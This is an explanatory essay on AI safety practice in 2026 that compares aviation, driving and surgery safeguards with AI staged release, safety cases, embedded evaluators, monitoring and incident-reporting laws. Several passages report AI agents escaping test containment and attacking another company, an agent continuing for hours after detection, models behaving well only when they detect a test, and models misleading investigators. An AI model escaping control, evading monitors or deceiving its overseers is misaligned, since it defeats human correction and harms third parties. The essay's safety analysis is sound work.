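If people learn enough from smaller failures to halve the risk with each generation, the total falls to about 4%. If greater ability doubles the risk while learning halves it, the two effects cancel and the total stays at 18%. These numbers are invented, but the dispute between OpenAI and Robinson is largely over which case is closest to the truth. OpenAI expects lessons from each generation to make the next one safer, while Robinson thinks the danger is growing faster than the company learns. Nobody can settle this by counting irreversible failures, because there have been none and the first would come too late to help.

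Smaller failures give only indirect evidence. Containment failed in July and again in September, which supports Robinson's view. But OpenAI responded much faster the second time, so it was learning something. Both could be true, since a company can respond faster each year even as the failures get larger.

There is also no test for when a system becomes able to resist correction, and a developer may find out only afterwards. In ordinary trial and error, developers run a system and use what they learn to decide whether to keep running it. Near the point where a system could resist correction, they would need good evidence about it before running it for the first time, and they could not get that evidence by using it.

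### Slowing down to gain time

In 2026 several people who had built their careers on rapid progress in AI began to ask for a slower pace. In June, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September he called on companies to deliberately slow the growth of their most powerful models. He proposed permanent access for independent evaluators, common standards among developers, and international coordination to restrict clearly dangerous uses. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with the direction but thought the details needed more work.

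Releasing models more slowly could give people time to learn from one model before they have to deal with the next. Suppose a developer releases a model every 10 weeks and needs 13 weeks to find and understand a serious fault, about as long as Anthropic took with its first three incidents. By then the next model has already been in use for three weeks, possibly with the same fault. If releases came every 20 weeks, the developer would have seven weeks to correct the fault before the next release.

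For a slowdown to work, people have to keep using and studying the existing models. If developers stopped all use, they would have more time but gain no operating experience. The most useful slowdown would therefore delay only new abilities.

One objection to a pause is that others won't slow down. President Trump has stressed that the United States must keep its lead over China. *Ynet*, an Israeli news site, reports that American and Israeli officials fear a pause by Western companies alone would give authoritarian governments a decisive advantage in cyber operations and war. This is a serious objection to a pause by one company or country, since a developer with a six-month lead can delay by at most six months in total before losing it. The objection is weaker against an agreement that includes the rivals, which Amodei also wants. But somebody would have to check that all sides were keeping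 to the agreement, which would be hard because much of the work happens in private data centres.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training these models, objects for a different reason. Tom's Hardware reports that he called Amodei's concerns a distraction and said that if experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". He also pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies already face when their agents do harm. Huang's company would lose sales in a slowdown, but liability does give companies a reason to be careful without anyone having to choose the right pace for the whole industry. Robinson also wants stronger incentives from outside. But liability works badly when victims don't know what harmed them, as happened with two of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked. It doesn't work at all when the harm is too large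 for any company to pay for, or leaves no court to hear the case.

Others worry that a pause could make the next step more dangerous. Altman made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), before he came to favor a slower pace. If companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips, the first model after the pause may be a much bigger jump than usual. Its developers would then have less relevant experience, since experience carries over best between similar models. This argument is stronger against a sudden stop and restart than against a steady slowdown or a pause that also limits the supply of chips.

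Wildavsky's objection also applies, because a slowdown delays whatever good the new models would have done. If a model could help cure a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, a six-month delay could lead to 50,000 more deaths. But a failure that turned the public against AI could delay the same cure for much longer, just as the Fukushima accident led Germany to close reactors that were working normally.

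At the end of September, the White House and the largest American AI companies agreed on a voluntary code that calls for stronger internal controls but has no legal force. OpenAI says it is willing to pause training or delay a launch if necessary. So for now, the companies mostly decide whether they have learned enough from one model to build the next.

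## Which practices let people gain experience before a failure can do great harm?

Regulators restrict what airlines may do at first, licensing laws restrict new drivers, and senior colleagues restrict trainee surgeons. These restrictions are relaxed as the airline, driver or surgeon gains experience. Aviation also collects reports of small mistakes so that crews can learn from each other's before anyone dies. AI developers have begun to adopt versions of all four practices, but they have more freedom than airlines, new drivers or trainee surgeons to decide when they are ready for the next step.

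### Flying further from an airport

A twin-engined airliner can fly on one engine, but it has to glide if both fail. American regulators therefore used to require these aircraft to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at single-engine speed. This forced them to detour towards Greenland and Iceland when crossing the Atlantic, as Air & Space Magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* describes.

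In 1985 the FAA began to relax the limit on how far twin-engine planes could fly from an airport, under a system called ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operational performance standards). That February a Boeing 767 flew from Boston to Paris with permission to be up to 120 minutes from an airport. According to AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever*, the flight carried FAA observers and a specially trained crew. By 1988 the FAA allowed 180 minutes.

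Most of the evidence came from ordinary flights. The Federal Register (2003) explains that permission for 120 minutes normally required at least 250,000 engine hours of reliable service in the world fleet. Regulators then wanted another 12 to 24 months of proof before extending it further. They also limited how often engines could shut down in flight. Thrust Flight, a flying school, puts the limit at one shutdown per 20,000 engine hours for 120 minutes. Defense Daily gives one per 50,000 hours for 180 minutes, and SKYbrary's *Extended Range Operations* gives one per 100,000 hours for anything longer.

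The last column of the table is a rough calculation for an eight-hour flight. It multiplies the chance that either engine fails by the chance that the other fails before the aircraft reaches an airport. If the airport is 180 minutes away, the result is (16 × 1/50,000) × (3 × 1/50,000), or about 2 in 100 million.

| Furthest from an airport | Maximum shutdown rate | Chance of losing both engines |
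|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 per 20,000 engine hours | 8 in 100 million flights |
| 180 minutes | 1 per 50,000 engine hours | 2 in 100 million flights |
| 330 minutes | 1 per 100,000 engine hours | 1 in 100 million flights |

Each step let airlines fly further from help but required more reliable engines, so the risk fell. Regulators could check reliability without waiting for a crash by counting engine shutdowns, which are common enough to measure and rarely hurt anyone. An engine type with the highest shutdown rate allowed for flying up to 120 minutes from an airport would have about 12 shutdowns in 250,000 hours, enough to distinguish a reliable engine from an unreliable one.

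The calculation assumes that engines fail independently. In 1983 mechanics left oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three stopped over the sea near Miami before the crew restarted one. ETOPS rules therefore limit when the same mechanic may do the same job on both engines of a twin-engine plane during one maintenance visit.

A good engine record is also no evidence that a flight is safe from other dangers. The FAA's final rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (Federal Register, 2007), also covers running out of fuel, fires in the hold and loss of cabin pressure. After two serious battery failures grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013, *ETOPS Exception to the 60-Minute Rule* (2013) argued that regulators should introduce other novel parts, such as lithium-ion batteries, in similar steps.

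Regulators have sometimes waived the early period of tighter limits. Boeing persuaded the FAA, partly by citing the plane's backup equipment, to let the 777 fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport as soon as it was delivered. European regulators held their airlines to 120 minutes for the first year.

Twinjets had made more than 5.5 million ETOPS flights by about the time of the 2007 rule, according to a document on AeroSavvy (2015), and some years earlier the fleet's engine shutdown rate was about half the limit for 180-minute ETOPS. Engine makers would probably have improved their engines anyway, so nobody can say how much of this reliability was due to ETOPS. But ETOPS gave them an unusually direct reward for reliability, since a better record let twinjets fly shorter routes.

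### Staged access to AI models

For an AI agent, the equivalent of distance from an airport is how much it can do before a person can step in or undo the damage. A shop might first have an agent draft refunds for staff to approve, then let it issue refunds of up to £20 on its own, and later up to £200, as long as wrong refunds stayed rare at each step.

OpenAI applies a looser version of this to whole models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, internal use and external use. According to a detailed summary in the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model must pass a safety review before each advance, and the review also covers its safeguards.

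During research, OpenAI keeps the model cut off from the internet because it doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. Employees then use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Before this step, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk, it tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can follow what it does. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, reviews alerts from internal use again and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

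Some abilities stay restricted after release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI offers its strongest abilities in cybersecurity and the life sciences only to defenders and researchers it has vetted.

ETOPS sets in advance how much evidence an airline needs, but 日本時事新聞 mentions no minimum number of tasks or maximum failure rate that a model must meet. Choosing such a number would be hard because nobody has found an equivalent of the engine shutdown, a small failure that reliably predicts large ones. An agent that almost never issues a wrong refund might still delete a database. Engines also stayed much the same as airlines went from flying 60 minutes from an airport to flying 180, whereas a company usually widens access to AI by releasing a more capable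 model.

Airlines also can't approve their own limits, or justify a longer one by pointing to a competitor with worse engines. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that this does not increase the overall risk.

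### Putting the argument in writing

In several industries the operator must write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Whoever approves the next stage needs this argument as well as the test results. Britain required a safety case for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

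A safety case for training an AI agent might claim that the agent can't do serious harm outside the company. The developer could support this with three smaller claims: that the agent can't reach the internet, that monitoring would detect it if it did, and that staff would stop it in time. A reviewer can then ask for evidence of each. OpenAI's incident in September would have disproved the first claim and cast doubt on the third.

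OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after that incident, proposes that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any such training of their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external use of the models.

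A safety case can also become mere paperwork, as it has in older industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the work had missed the danger, largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Kroll and colleagues think many audits and documents in AI are likewise rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk.

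### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can check whether a company's argument is true if they can see enough. American nuclear plants must give the government's resident inspectors the same access as regular employees. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised similar access for independent evaluators at OpenAI. Anthropic had given METR's researchers employee-level access before OpenAI began its own programme.

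On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

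The evaluators have less access than Altman promised. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that they can't read the company's internal messages, can speak to only some of its staff, and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo's six-person team has four months and Transluce has six weeks. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but it must independently confirm anything it learns from an employee or get OpenAI to attest to it. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, reportedly for sharing information improperly with outside evaluators, said that these terms would make it easy for the company to hide problems. Their dismissal may also make other staff reluctant to talk.

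HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports OpenAI's reply that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices and the work is worth doing. But unlike nuclear inspectors, who work for the regulator, these organisations work by agreement with the company they are examining.

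### Starting new drivers with limits

Restrictions can also apply to the person. Under *graduated driver licensing*, which American states began to introduce in 1996, a teenager first drives with an experienced adult in the car. In the second stage, before getting a full licence, the teenager may drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers, when crashes are most likely.

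*Graduated driver licensing and motor vehicle crashes involving teenage drivers* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) pooled the results of earlier studies. In places with graduated licensing, crash rates were 22% lower among 16-year-olds and 6% lower among 17-year-olds, with no difference among 18-year-olds. The paper calls this result exploratory because it pooled few studies. *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* reports reductions of 16% at age 16 and 11% at age 17.

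Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2022), in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, reviewed 34 studies and judged them too different to pool. In the five studies that measured crashes per head among 16-year-olds, the rate fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year. Crashes per licensed driver generally fell too, which suggests that the decline was not only due to fewer 16-year-olds driving. The reviewers could not determine which restrictions did the most good.

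The benefit of graduated licensing may not last. *Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16-19 year old drivers* found that states with stronger programmes had 12% more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds, and no clear change for ages 16 to 19 combined. According to MDedge, a medical news service, the study estimated that all the programmes since 1996 were associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-olds but 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds, which is a net reduction of 262.

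Some teenagers may wait until they are 18 to get a licence because most states' restrictions no longer apply at that age. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* mentions this explanation but says there was little reliable data on it. If it is right, some drivers now miss the supervised stage. That would fit the higher first-year crash rate of people licensed at 18 in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*. Another possibility is that 18-year-olds who had obeyed the restrictions still had little experience of driving at night with friends.

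New users of Claude Code used to start in something like a learner stage, in which they approved each action, until Anthropic made an automatic check the default. A company that wanted to restore this stage could start new customers with an agent that can only read files, then let it edit copies, and finally the real files.

Customers could avoid these limits by switching to a competitor's agent, much as teenagers can avoid the limits on young drivers by waiting until 18 to get a license. They might also learn little about supervising risky actions if their agent never took any. To test whether the limits reduce harm, a company could randomly assign new customers narrow or wide permissions, then count the serious mistakes that reached their real systems. The count should continue for a year after the limits end, because the driving studies suggest that limits may only delay some of the harm.

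### Practising where mistakes are cheap

Trainee surgeons can practise keyhole operations on a simulator that records their time and errors as they handle instruments and watch a screen. In the operating theatre, they usually assist first, then do the easier parts, and then perform the whole operation beside a surgeon who can take over.

In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (2002), Neal Seymour and colleagues randomly assigned 16 surgical trainees to ordinary training with or without a simulator, then watched each remove part of the tissue around a real patient's gallbladder. The simulator group worked 29% faster and made an average of 1.2 errors per operation, compared with 7.4 in the other group.

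In a Danish trial, Christian Larsen and colleagues (2009) had 21 trainees in gynaecology perform a keyhole operation. Those who had trained on a simulator took 12 minutes, half as long as the others, and performed like surgeons who had done 20 to 50 such procedures. Since surgeons cause most bile duct injuries early in their experience of keyhole surgery, skipping even part of that period could spare many patients from injury. But this trial was far too small to show whether simulators prevent rare injuries.

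AI developers use sandboxes much as surgeons use simulators, but sandboxes are less certain to contain mistakes. OpenAI's agents escaped their tests and broke into another company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compares this to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight.

Trainee surgeons still have a reason to learn when they know the patient is simulated, but an AI model that detects a test may behave well only while the test lasts.

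An AI developer's internal use of its own models resembles a trainee surgeon's supervised first operation, but it is harder to supervise. A senior surgeon knows the operation better than the trainee and can follow every movement, whereas an AI agent may work faster than its supervisor can read, on a task the supervisor could not do. OpenAI therefore automatically monitors all internal use of its most advanced models, and by default has software check risky actions by its coding agents.

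Mistakes in internal use may also do serious harm. Transformer notes that companies use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, so a model that altered results could affect its successors. A malicious employee could misuse a model that still lacks the safeguards of the public version.

### Reporting mistakes without being punished

In October 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight misread their instructions on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

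The FAA then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake or sees a danger sends NASA a report. Analysts remove anything that could identify the sender and add the report to a public database. If the danger is urgent, they alert the people who can fix it. The FAA agrees not to punish most unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

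People have sent roughly two million reports to NASA's aviation safety reporting system, and many have led to specific fixes, such as changes to a confusing chart. Nobody can say how many crashes this has prevented, because every airline has had access to the system, so there is no comparison group. NASA also warns against using the reports to calculate how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary.

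Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI started an internal process for reporting safety problems in September 2026, when it disclosed six more incidents. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and its internal safety group settles disagreements. OpenAI also searches for incidents itself, which makes sense because an agent may not report its own mistakes. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead the people investigating them.

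But an OpenAI employee reports to the employer, while a pilot can report to an agency that neither employs nor regulates pilots. A process inside one company also doesn't alert other companies, just as United's warning never reached TWA. According to an ITPro headline, misconfigurations from the testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared reporting system might have let the first company to find such a problem warn the others.

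### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States now require some developers to report serious incidents.

| Place | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| California | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
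| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

Illinois has also passed a law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU code. The framework says that investigations of serious incidents can inform the company's risk assessments.

These duties begin at a much higher level of harm than NASA's system does. EU law covers incidents that lead to deaths, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, among other harms. California's law covers deaths and injuries when a developer loses control of a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control only if the deception clearly increases the risk of catastrophe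 and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and happened during a test, which helps explain why a legal expert doubted that it would qualify under the state laws. The EU code comes closer to covering such an attack, because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

Another gap in New York's law is that it decides which models to cover partly by how much computing power and money went into training them. Matias and Zhang would rather judge a system by what it can do on its own, which tools it has and where people use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A model that was cheap to train could therefore cause a serious incident without its developer having to report it.

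California also sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If a court examines that claim, the public may learn about failures that no reporting law would have revealed.

### Which AI practices have been shown to work?

Most of these practices are too new to have results, and much of the evidence about the others comes from the companies themselves.

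| Practice | Status in December 2026 | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring | In use | Caught the September breach |
| Review before each stage | In use at OpenAI | The company dropped a planned release in September |
| Restricted access to the strongest abilities | In use | No comparison with wider access |
| Safety cases for training | OpenAI is still developing them | None yet |
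| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI's four agreements date from November | Reports still to come, but METR's earlier visit produced findings |
| Legal duty to report incidents | In force in the EU and California | Unclear, since many failures fall below the threshold |

Monitoring is the practice with the best evidence. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, its newer monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The September breach is better evidence than this replay because nobody knew in advance what the agent would do.

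In September the system detected the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the agent kept working for about another two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI now says it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the September delay seems to have come before anyone gave the order to stop, so halting the agent faster after the order would alone have saved little time.
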